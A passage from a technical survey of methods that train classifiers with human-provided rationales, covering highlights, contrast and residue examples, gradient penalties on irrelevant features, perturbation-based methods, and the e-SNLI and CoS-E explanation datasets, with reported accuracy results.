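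They tried the annotator model on 100 reviews from each of four annotators. It raised accuracy from 70–73% to 74–77%, while contrast examples raised an SVM's accuracy from 70–72% to 72–75%. On the larger set of highlights, the annotator model was more accurate than the contrast method at every training size, but the difference was not significant with 200, 1,000 or 1,600 reviews. Individual style made some difference, since accuracy was usually lower, at 71–75%, when they interpreted one person's highlights with another's style parameters. In most cases it was still higher than with no highlights.

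### Highlights made by machine

*Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification* (Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie, 2010) cast doubt on whether these gains showed that the classifiers had learned from people's reasons, by using the contrast method without human highlights. One version took its highlights from OpinionFinder, an existing program that finds positive and negative phrases in text. Another used a hand-made list of about 8,000 words with their usual sentiment. Both versions extended each hit to the full sentence and kept only sentences whose sentiment matched the review's label. A third version picked a quarter of the sentences at random.

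The table gives their accuracy on the film reviews. The last column is an F-score for overlap with the human highlights. It combines the share of chosen sentences that matched the highlights with the share of the highlights that those sentences covered.

| Source of highlights | Accuracy | Overlap with human highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.56% | – |
| People | 91.61% | – |
| OpinionFinder | 91.78% | 49.5 |
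| Word list | 91.39% | 52.6 |
| Random sentences | 90.00% | 27.3 |
| OpinionFinder and people | 92.50% | – |

Highlights from OpinionFinder and from the word list helped as much as human highlights, though they matched the human ones only moderately. Both resources already contain people's judgments about which words express praise or criticism. Those judgments hold for most films, so collecting them again for each review adds little. A subject without such a word list would have no comparable replacement for human highlights.

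The random sentences gave nearly half of the improvement that human highlights gave, so a good part of the benefit didn't depend on knowing where the evidence was. One likely reason is that every highlight adds a short training example with a correct label, and even a random sentence from a positive review tends to contain more praise than blame. On reviews of books, DVDs and videos, random sentences raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points, about as much as more carefully chosen highlights. Yessenalina and colleagues suspected this was because product reviews are short and mostly opinion, which makes almost any sentence a reasonable highlight.

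A study that compares human highlights with no highlights, but not with random highlights, will therefore overstate how much the classifier has learned from the reasons. None of the other studies in this section included random highlights as a control.

### Residue examples

Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011), in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, took on the harder task of identifying the causes of aviation incidents from reports that pilots and controllers had sent to a NASA database. There were 14 possible causes, including fatigue, weather and poor communication, and a report could have several. The 1,233 training reports had 5,482 highlights in total. Typical highlights were "tired" for physical factors and "did not hear" for communication. Only the causes that were present had highlights, since people don't write reports to explain which causes were absent.

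Contrast examples hardly helped. The F-score, which here combines precision (the share of predicted causes that were correct) and recall (the share of true causes the system found), rose only from 42.2 to 43.2. Abedin and colleagues then tried the opposite of a contrast example. A residue example keeps a single highlight and deletes everything else, and the full report must score higher than the residue by a margin:

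$$w\cdot x_i - w\cdot r_{ij} \ge \mu\,(1-\xi''_{ij})$$

where $r_{ij}$ now stands for the $j$th highlight of report $i$ on its own. They reasoned that annotators don't mark all the evidence, so the classifier should also learn from the rest of the text.

Residue examples alone brought the F-score to 49.0, raising recall from 36.2% to 72.8% but lowering precision from 50.8% to 36.9%. The classifier now assigned causes much more often, and lowering its threshold might have produced some of the same gain. Training with both contrast and residue examples, with the highlighted phrases as extra features, gave an F-score of 49.5. A preliminary version that combined several highlights in each artificial example and added negative examples reached 52.9.

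The residue constraint does harm when the unmarked text contains shortcuts, because it strengthens them. After one highlight is removed from a report, the constraint requires the remaining text to support the label. In the film example, this would raise the weight of "animated". The constraint makes sense if the unmarked text is mostly overlooked evidence.

Abedin and colleagues also examined their best system's mistakes, in more detail than any of the other studies. In 100 test reports, they found 62 cases where the system named a cause that the annotator had not, and they identified the feature that contributed most to each. In 12 cases, the system had learned a shortcut despite being trained with highlights. It relied on a word with no sensible connection to the cause, such as "ability" as a sign of a bad attitude, because the word happened to be common in the relevant training reports.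 In 17 other cases, the word was relevant but the context was wrong, as when a report mentioned "minimal damage" as a result of the incident and not its cause. They did not repeat the analysis for the system trained without highlights, so their results don't show whether highlights made such errors rarer.

### Images

Deleting a phrase from a bag of words is easy, but painting over a region of an image creates new edges and colors that the classifier may respond to. *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition* (Donahue and Grauman, 2011) avoided this by representing each image as a list of automatically extracted small local patterns. Annotators outlined the regions that had decided the label, and the contrast example was the same list without the patterns inside the outlines.

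They also let people name attributes as reasons. If an annotator called the person in an image attractive because they were smiling, the contrast example was the same except for a lower "smiling" score. People could give these reasons for each image or once for a whole category.

On photographs of 15 kinds of scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, outlines gave better results than every alternative for 13, although most gains were small. The alternatives included training on the outlined regions alone, which usually did worse. This agrees with Zaidan and colleagues' findings for text.

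The other task was to predict whether users of a rating website had found a person attractive. Training on 25 outlined photographs of men per class gave 55.40% accuracy, against 54.86% for 100 photographs per class without outlines. Donahue and Grauman estimated that outlining a photograph took less than four times as long as labeling it, so they counted this as a saving of time. The comparison is weak evidence, because guessing would give 50% accuracy and the researchers drew the outlines themselves. With outlines from 104 crowd workers, accuracy was 53.73%. For women, accuracy was slightly lower with 25 outlined photographs than with 25 plain ones.

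Attributes worked better when people gave them once for a whole category. With 15 training images per class, this raised accuracy from 64.60% to 68.14% for men and from 51.74% to 55.65% for women, with almost no extra annotation work. The images showed public figures, and Donahue and Grauman had labeled each person once, so a classifier could have learned to recognize the individuals. They never put the same person in both the training and the test images, so that this could not inflate the results.

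### Highlights in a neural network

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, were the first to use rationales in a neural text classifier. They began with a convolutional network, which slides small filters over a text to detect short sequences of words. Their version has two stages:

1. The network learns from the highlights to estimate, for every sentence, the probability that it supports a positive label ($p_{\text{pos}}$), a negative label ($p_{\text{neg}}$) or neither.
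2. It adds up the sentence vectors $x_{ij}$ of document $i$, each multiplied by the larger of the first two probabilities, and classifies the sum:

$$x_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\max\{p_{\text{pos}}^{ij},\, p_{\text{neg}}^{ij}\}$$

Sentences that don't look like evidence, and any shortcuts in them, therefore have little influence on the result. Contrast examples don't limit a sentence's influence in this way. But the first stage is also a trained classifier, so it may select sentences based on the wrong features.

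On the film reviews the network reached 90.43%, compared with 87.14% for a similar network without highlights. A third network, which had to learn from the labels alone which sentences to emphasize, got 86.69%, so the improvement came from the highlights rather than from weighting sentences. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the 2007 contrast method and tested it on all 1,800 highlighted reviews in turn, instead of a single set of 200. It scored 88.89%, against 86.44% for a plain SVM, a smaller gain than in the original study.

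The other four datasets contained medical articles, and the task was to judge whether a clinical trial had guarded against certain kinds of bias, such as patients knowing which treatment they received. The articles had about 300 sentences each, and few of them were relevant. The network with highlights beat the one without by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The contrast method beat a plain SVM by 0.4 to 2.4 points, but on two of the four datasets it did worse than an SVM that used pairs of words as additional features.

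### Test data like the training data

All of these studies used test data from the same source as the training data, so they measured accuracy and, in some cases, the reduction in labels needed, but not reliance on shortcuts. Highlights usually raised accuracy by a few percentage points. There was less evidence that they allowed classifiers to be trained with fewer labels.

Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained the 2007 contrast method on film reviews and tested it on other kinds of text. Highlights raised accuracy on film reviews from 75.2% to 79.1%, which was within the variation between runs. They raised it from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp reviews and from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon reviews. The Yelp and Amazon gains are far larger than any the original studies reported, and they fit the idea that highlights steer a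 classifier toward words like "horrible" that mean the same everywhere.

However, the SVM without highlights scored close to chance on every outside dataset, and shortcuts are only one possible reason. Katakkar and colleagues set $\mu$, $C$ and $C_{\text{contrast}}$ to 1 without tuning them. Even on film reviews, both versions lost more than five points when the training set grew from 900 reviews to 1,200, which suggests that the settings were poor. A well-tuned SVM might have done better on Yelp and Amazon without highlights, so adding them might have helped less.

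## Penalizing models for using features people mark as irrelevant, from 2017

Highlighting the evidence a model should use weakens a shortcut only indirectly, while an irrelevance mask marks the shortcut itself as something to ignore. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells a story about a father who stands on a motorway bridge with his son and calls out whenever a sports car passes. After ten minutes the son says he understands, then points at an old red Volkswagen Beetle, having concluded that all sports cars are red. Seeing more red sports cars wouldn't have corrected him, but being told that color doesn't matter would have.

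In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a way to train a neural network not to rely on features that a person marks as irrelevant. Training penalizes the network if its output is sensitive to those features.

### The gradient penalty

Training minimizes

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

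$y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the network's predicted probability for that class, $x_{nd}$ is feature $d$ of the example, and $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked that feature as irrelevant for the example and 0 otherwise.

The $y_{nk}$ term is the ordinary loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The $\lambda_1$ term adds up the squared input gradients for the marked features. The $\lambda_2$ term is standard weight decay, which keeps weights small. Like the slope fitting of the 1990s, the method trains on derivatives, but the target slope of zero comes from a person rather than from other networks.

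Ross and colleagues used the gradient of the log probabilities because it worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why. Suppose a model gives one class probability $p$, and feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the score behind $p$. The slope of $p$ with respect to that feature is $p(1-p)\,w_j$, while the slope of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)\,w_j$. When $p$ is 0.99, the slope of the probability is only about 0.01 times the weight, but the slope of the summed logarithms is 0.98 times the weight, ignoring sign. A penalty on the slope of the probability would almost vanish once the model was confident, even if it was confident because of the shortcut.

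They considered enlarging the gradients of relevant features instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. Many good models should also have small gradients in clear cases. If a photograph obviously shows a cat, a slightly brighter whisker shouldn't affect the answer.

They also preferred penalizing the marked features to deleting them, because people's masks can be imprecise. With a penalty, a marked feature can still influence the model somewhat if it reduces the ordinary loss enough. Examples without masks add nothing to the penalty, so people can mark as few examples as they like.

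### A worked example

Suppose a linear model sees two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each +1 or −1, that always equal the label in training. When the model is used, $x_1$ still equals the label but $x_2$ is random. The model predicts the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose training requires the weights to add up to 1 and otherwise keeps their squares small.

Without a penalty, both weights are 0.5. When $x_2$ becomes random, it agrees with $x_1$ half the time, and the model is right. The rest of the time the two cancel out and the prediction is no better than chance, so overall accuracy is 75%.

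The input gradient of a linear score is just the weight, so a penalty on $x_2$ adds $\lambda w_2^2$. Training now minimizes

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \lambda w_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

which gives

$$w_1 = \frac{1+\lambda}{2+\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{2+\lambda}$$

Any positive $\lambda$ makes $w_1$ larger than $w_2$, so the predicted sign always matches the sign of $x_1$ and accuracy returns to 100%. But the model still gives the shortcut a small weight, which is 0.1 when $\lambda = 8$.

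Now add $x_3$, a second shortcut that nobody has marked. It also equals the label in training and is random in use.

| Features | Penalty on $x_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Accuracy in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 75% |
| Two | $\lambda = 8$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | 100% |
| Three | none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 75% |
| Three | $\lambda = 8$ | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 75% |

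The penalty reduces the weight on $x_2$ as intended, but that weight moves equally to $x_1$ and $x_3$. The model now relies more on the unmarked shortcut, $x_3$, and its accuracy doesn't improve. Without the penalty, it fails when both shortcuts point the wrong way, which happens a quarter of the time. With the penalty, the random $x_2$ breaks the tie whenever $x_3$ is wrong, so the model fails in half of those cases.

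### Tests with planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues first tested the penalty on shortcuts they had planted themselves, so the masks were exact and complete. One dataset was Decoy MNIST, the digits with gray corner squares. Their network had scored only 55% on the shifted test, while the same kind of network scored 96% on digits without squares. When they penalized the network for using the squares during training, accuracy on the shifted test rose to about 96%.

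Another dataset, Iris-Cancer, had 100 examples, each combining four measurements of a flower with 30 measurements from an unrelated breast cancer dataset, paired so that the species always matched the diagnosis. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. After training with masks that marked the flower measurements as irrelevant, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

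The third test used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colors, which a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same color and the three top-middle pixels all had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time it was trained, but switched to the other rule when masks marked the corners as irrelevant. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the training images, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some images with masks.

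Masks could also reduce the number of labels needed. When they covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But masking the corners lowered accuracy when there were few images. The remaining rule, that three pixels have different colors, is perhaps harder to learn because it can be met in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four. A mask that removes a shortcut may therefore increase the number of labels a model needs.

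Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of networks for cases where nobody knows which features to mark. After training each network, the program masks the features with the largest gradients and trains another. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the accuracy on ordinary digits, although some later networks went back to using the squares. This procedure might uncover a feature like $x_3$, but only if the expert can recognize it as a shortcut.

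### How strong to make the penalty

Researchers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data held out from training. This does not work if the validation data contain the same shortcut. In the two-feature example, validation accuracy would be 100% for every $\lambda$, including zero. If the shortcut is more reliable than the real evidence, validation accuracy will be higher without the penalty.

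Ross and colleagues recommended increasing $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equally large at the start of training. In their experiments, accuracy on the shifted test was highest in this range, and making $\lambda_1$ ten times larger or smaller made little difference. A much stronger penalty overwhelmed the ordinary loss, and the network's predictions were no better than chance. Without a shifted test, though, people who follow this advice on a new problem can't check whether it worked.

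### Skin lesions and diseased leaves

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied a naturally occurring shortcut. In a public collection of skin-lesion images, about half of the benign lesions had a colorful patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. A network trained on these images learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. The researchers located the patches with a program that searched for colors unlike the surrounding skin, which spared them from drawing 20,000 masks by hand.

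CDEP replaces the input gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the part due to a chosen group of features and the rest. It penalizes the part due to the patch as a whole. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the F-score from 0.56 to 0.61, but leaving the patched images out of the training data raised the score to 0.59, so most of the gain was available without any attribution method.

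The 2017 gradient penalty lowered the F-score to 0.46. Rieger and colleagues argue that penalizing the gradients of single pixels doesn't help with larger structures such as patches. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the gradient penalty needed so much memory that they had to use small batches and could not try many settings. On Decoy MNIST, where memory was not a problem, the gradient penalty scored 99.0% and CDEP scored 97.2%.

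A mask over pixels also can't separate a shortcut from the evidence if both are in the same place. In another experiment by Rieger and colleagues, each digit had its own color in training, and the colors were inverted in the test. An ordinary network got 0.2% right, and the gradient penalty made no difference. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalizing the contribution of single pixels, which carry color but not shape. This was better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the network still depended heavily on color.

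Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found a shortcut in their own plant research. They had photographed pieces of sugar beet leaf, some infected with a fungus, on a nutrient gel. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary color photographs, and identified the infected samples with 99% accuracy. That accuracy seemed too high for such a difficult task. Attributions showed that for infected samples the network relied mainly on the gel, which reflected light differently under healthy and infected leaves.

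They proposed correcting such models interactively. The model outputs a prediction with an attribution, a person corrects one or both, and training continues with the corrections. For the leaves, a plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, and this single decision determined the masks for every image. They applied the gradient penalty to the network's last convolutional layer, whose units respond to larger patterns than single pixels.

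Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%. There were no test images without the shortcut, so Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background with a uniform color. Correction raised accuracy from 81% to 87% when they used the average color of the background, and from 50%, no better than guessing, to 82% when they used the average color of the whole image. With ordinary color photographs, no setting they tried stopped the network from using the background, probably because three color channels contain too little information about the disease in the leaf itself.

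The interactive approach can also use counterexamples, which are copies of training examples with the marked feature randomized and the label unchanged. These work with any model, including those without gradients. On pictures of clothing that had gray squares in the corners, adding one counterexample per image raised accuracy on the shifted test from 48% to 82%. Adding three per image raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty.

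### Names of groups in toxicity and hate-speech classifiers

Words such as "gay", "black" and "Muslim" occur so often in abusive comments that classifiers learn to treat the words as abuse. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a network on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic, compared with 8.5% for "I am straight".

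They penalized attributions to a list of identity terms, using integrated gradients instead of the plain input gradient. This method starts from an uninformative input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A word can therefore receive a large attribution even if the gradient at $x$ itself is close to zero because the model's prediction is already confident. The calculation takes a lot of compute, and training took 30 minutes instead of one.

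After training with the penalty, the two sentences had toxicity probabilities of 14.1% and 14.4%. On the original test comments, the F-score rose from 0.728 to 0.752. Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder lowered it to 0.607. Liu and Avci also built a shifted test by filling templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___" with different identity terms. The chance that the classifier would score a random toxic sentence higher than a random harmless one was 88.5% for the ordinary classifier, 93.0% with placeholders and 95.2% with the penalty. Error rates also became nearly equal across identity terms.

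Whether a post is hate speech may depend on whom it is about, so identity terms can be relevant. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore wanted a classifier to ignore these words on their own but still use them in combination with their context. They measured a word's importance by how much the hate-speech score changed when they hid the word, averaged over many versions of the sentence with the nearby words rewritten by a language model. This average mostly leaves out effects that depend on a particular context, so the classifier can still use those effects when the average is penalized.

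They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and penalized it for giving importance to 25 identity terms. To test it on a different kind of text, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these terms but no hate speech outside quotations.

| Training | F-score on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8% |
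| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty ten times as strong | 66.7 | 90.1% |

A classifier that never predicted hate speech would get 100% on the news articles, so the two columns have to be read together. The strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the words did, and the classifier found more of the hate speech, 69% compared with 60%. These results are averages over ten runs, which makes them more reliable than most in this area, but the differences in F-score are about as large as the variation between runs. When trained on posts from a white supremacist forum, ordinary BERT already got 92.3% of the news articles right. The strong penalty raised this to 95.4% and hardly changed the F-score.

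Masks were unusually easy to make in these two studies because a short list of words covered every example. The studies also provide better evidence about shortcuts than the highlighting studies, because they tested models on text where the identity terms no longer predicted the label.

### Comparing the methods

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe interactive correction as four steps: selecting examples, explaining the model's predictions, obtaining feedback, and revising the model. They compared six methods that differ in how they explain predictions and revise the model. Five change the loss. Four of these penalize the model for using irrelevant regions, and the fifth, HINT, rewards it for using relevant ones. The sixth method adds counterexamples to the training data.

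The table gives test accuracy. The digit and clothing images had gray corner squares that encoded the label only in training. The skin image test set contained no colored patches.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on a late layer (Grad-CAM) | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
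| Penalty based on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for relevant regions (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Trained without gray squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

The original gradient penalty did as well as the best of the newer methods on the planted shortcuts. Rewarding relevant regions had no effect on the clothing images, which supports Ross and colleagues' decision to shrink irrelevant gradients. A network can use both the shirt and the gray square, so rewarding it for using the shirt doesn't discourage it from using the square.

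The gradient penalty also needed little feedback. A few dozen masks were enough, and masks covering only half of each square raised accuracy on the digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for full masks. Counterexamples needed many more masks, and their gain fell from 20 points to 6.7 when the masks covered only half of each square. CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits when Friedrich and colleagues deliberately misplaced the masks, almost as much as with correct ones, so the masks can't have accounted for much of its gain.

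Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the square various attribution methods marked as important. After training with the gradient penalty, input gradients marked none of it. LIME, which removes parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, marked 32%, down from 60%. The penalty changed input gradients, which it was designed to change, much more than it changed other attributions.

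On the skin images, no method improved accuracy, although attributions to the patches fell. Friedrich and colleagues see the drop as a sign that the correction worked, but it only shows that the explanations became more plausible. When they penalized the patches, the attributions also highlighted the dark corners of some images, which may be another shortcut, like $x_3$ in the worked example.

### Zero slope at the training points

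A more basic objection is that the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a shortcut usually changes a lot when the model is used. For example, a square may go from black to white, or a patch may disappear. This doesn't matter in a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere, but in a neural network the gradient with respect to the shortcut can be zero at every training example even if the output depends entirely on the shortcut.

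Take a shortcut $x$ that is always −1 or +1 and matches the label, and a model that computes

$$f(x) = \frac{3x - x^3}{2}$$

At $x = 1$ the output is 1, and at $x = -1$ it is −1, so the model fits the labels perfectly using only the shortcut. Its slope is $3(1-x^2)/2$, which is zero at both points. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, and training does not change the model. The slope is steep between the two points, where there are no training examples.

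Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proved a general version of this point for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model. Even when the prediction's slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut still changes the prediction, and larger changes have larger effects. The effect becomes negligible only if the whole function is very smooth. Strong weight decay can make a neural network this smooth, but it also weakens the network's response to the features it should use.

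They proposed changing the marked features during training and requiring the prediction to stay correct:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \left\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big) \right\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $m_n$ is the mask. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the change $\epsilon$ affects only the marked features, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change. In the cubic example, if $\kappa$ is at least 2, the change can turn $x = 1$ into $x = -1$, which makes the prediction wrong and the loss high.

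Finding the worst possible change is hard, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. These were adding random noise, searching step by step for a damaging change, and calculating an upper limit on the damage by tracking the range of values each part of the network could take. They judged the results mainly by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples the model handles worst, such as benign lesions without patches.

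On the leaf images, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty, 78.5% with the step-by-step search and 80.1% with the calculated limit and the gradient penalty together. On a harder version of Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut filled half of each image, the gradient penalty alone reached 46.2% and the search alone 51.4%, but the two together reached 95.8%.

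The perturbation methods struggled there because so many pixels contained the shortcut. Heo and colleagues show why for random noise, using a linear model with $D$ identical copies of a shortcut and one slightly noisy relevant feature. The weight on the relevant feature is $K/(K+D)$, where a larger $K$ means less noise in that feature. With $K = 10$, the relevant feature gets 91% of the weight when there is one copy of the shortcut and 10% when there are 90. The random changes to the copies average out, so the model can still use the shortcut by combining them, a weakness the gradient penalty doesn't have.

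Two details weaken the evidence from these experiments. In the validation data for the digits, the shortcut no longer matched the label, so Heo and colleagues could tune their settings in a way that Ross and colleagues had considered unavailable. In the skin experiment, combining the search with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. An ordinary network treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer, so a network that no longer does this calls more unpatched lesions benign, including some that are malignant.

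### Keeping the gradient small over a whole region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, returned to penalizing the gradient, but over a region around each example instead of at a single point:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert_2$$

The penalty is the model's largest gradient on the marked features anywhere in this region. In the cubic example, the slope at $x = 0$ is 1.5, so the penalty detects it if the region around a training point extends that far. If the gradient is small throughout the region, changing the marked features within it can't change the output much, even without heavy weight decay.

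They approximated the maximum in three ways: sampling random points, searching step by step, and calculating an upper limit. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Perturbation and gradient" is a combination from Heo and colleagues, the strongest earlier one in their comparison. The last column is the version with the calculated limit.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Perturbation and gradient | Gradient over a region |
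| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with planted squares | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| Skin images with colored patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

The new penalty clearly improved results on Decoy MNIST. On the skin images with colored patches, the version in the table scored about the same as the earlier combination, while random sampling, the crudest approximation, reached 78.2%. On the leaves, results for several methods varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was about 21 points for the gradient penalty and 29 for random sampling, but only 1 for the calculated limit.

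Ghitu and colleagues found that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough to counter the planted shortcuts. On film reviews with planted shortcuts, worst-group accuracy was 64.7% with the gradient penalty and 83.0% with the step-by-step search. They reported no results for the calculated limit on this task or on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Such limits become very loose in large networks, and Heo and colleagues had recommended them only for networks with a few layers. Larger networks require sampling or searching instead, which can miss the places where the gradient is steepest.

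## Written explanations as training data: e-SNLI and CoS-E, from 2018

A gradient penalty can't use a written explanation directly. From 2018, researchers mostly used written explanations to train language models to explain their answers as well as give them, which they called self-rationalization. They hoped that a model that also had to produce a reason would rely less on giveaway words like "sleeping". Two large datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E, made it possible to test this.

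### Collecting e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 crowd workers explain the labels in SNLI, with one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair. The workers saw both sentences and the correct label. For entailment, they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that wasn't in the premise, but for the other two labels one good reason was enough. An explanation also had to make sense on its own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women."

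In one pair, the premise is that an adult holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the contradiction with "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Workers first highlighted the important words, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them and some other words. The web form blocked very short explanations and copies of either sentence. Many workers still filled in a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these templates and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. They estimated a final error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several reasons or repeated the hypothesis. Some copying remained, and *NILE* (2020), which trained a later system on e-SNLI, dropped every training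 example whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis. This left about 532,000 of 549,000 examples.

The phrasing of the explanations also gives away the label. Workers often wrote "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for a contradiction and "X implies Y" for an entailment. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time.

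### CoS-E and its replacement

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) collected written explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The resulting dataset, CoS-E, covers 8,560 questions with three answer options, and a later version covers 10,962 questions with five. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

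For CoS-E, workers saw the correct answer, highlighted relevant words in the question and wrote at least four words on why the answer was the most appropriate. Rajani and colleagues blocked explanations that only copied the question or an answer choice, and replaced those that only said the answer was the one correct option. But only one worker explained each question, and many poor explanations remained. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) cite the explanation "american horror comedy film directed" for the answer "cooties". Their raters found that 16% of a sample of CoS-E explanations supported the answer, compared with 78% for e-SNLI. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that about a fifth of the explanations in the five-option version of CoS-E come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question. *COPA-SSE* (2022), which presents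 another set of commonsense explanations, reports that one of its researchers read 1,200 explanations from CoS-E and found only a small fraction acceptable.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues made the most detailed check in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022). They sorted all 1,221 validation explanations in the five-option version of CoS-E by whether they gave away the answer and whether they added background knowledge.

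| | Gives away the answer | Doesn't give it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds none | 44.8% | 43.7% |

Fewer than one explanation in twenty added knowledge without also giving away the answer.

In 2021 Aggarwal and colleagues published ECQA, a new set of explanations for the CoS-E questions that cover why the correct option is right and why each of the others is wrong. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) compares the two datasets on the question "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?" The CoS-E explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". The ECQA explanation is that a cat communicates by meowing, not by sleeping all day or shedding fur. A survey, *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), treats ECQA as the replacement for CoS-E, which it describes as too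 noisy.

Sun and colleagues had raters compare the two sets of explanations on 120 questions. The raters found background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of those from CoS-E. However, the ECQA explanations also gave away the answer more often (83.3% compared with 43.3%). ECQA explanations always discuss the correct option first, so a model that reads them could learn to pick whichever option comes first. Shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut.

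### Explaining before or after the answer

Camburu and colleagues tried two designs on e-SNLI. In the predict-then-explain design, a network reads the two sentences and chooses a label, then writes an explanation for that label. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

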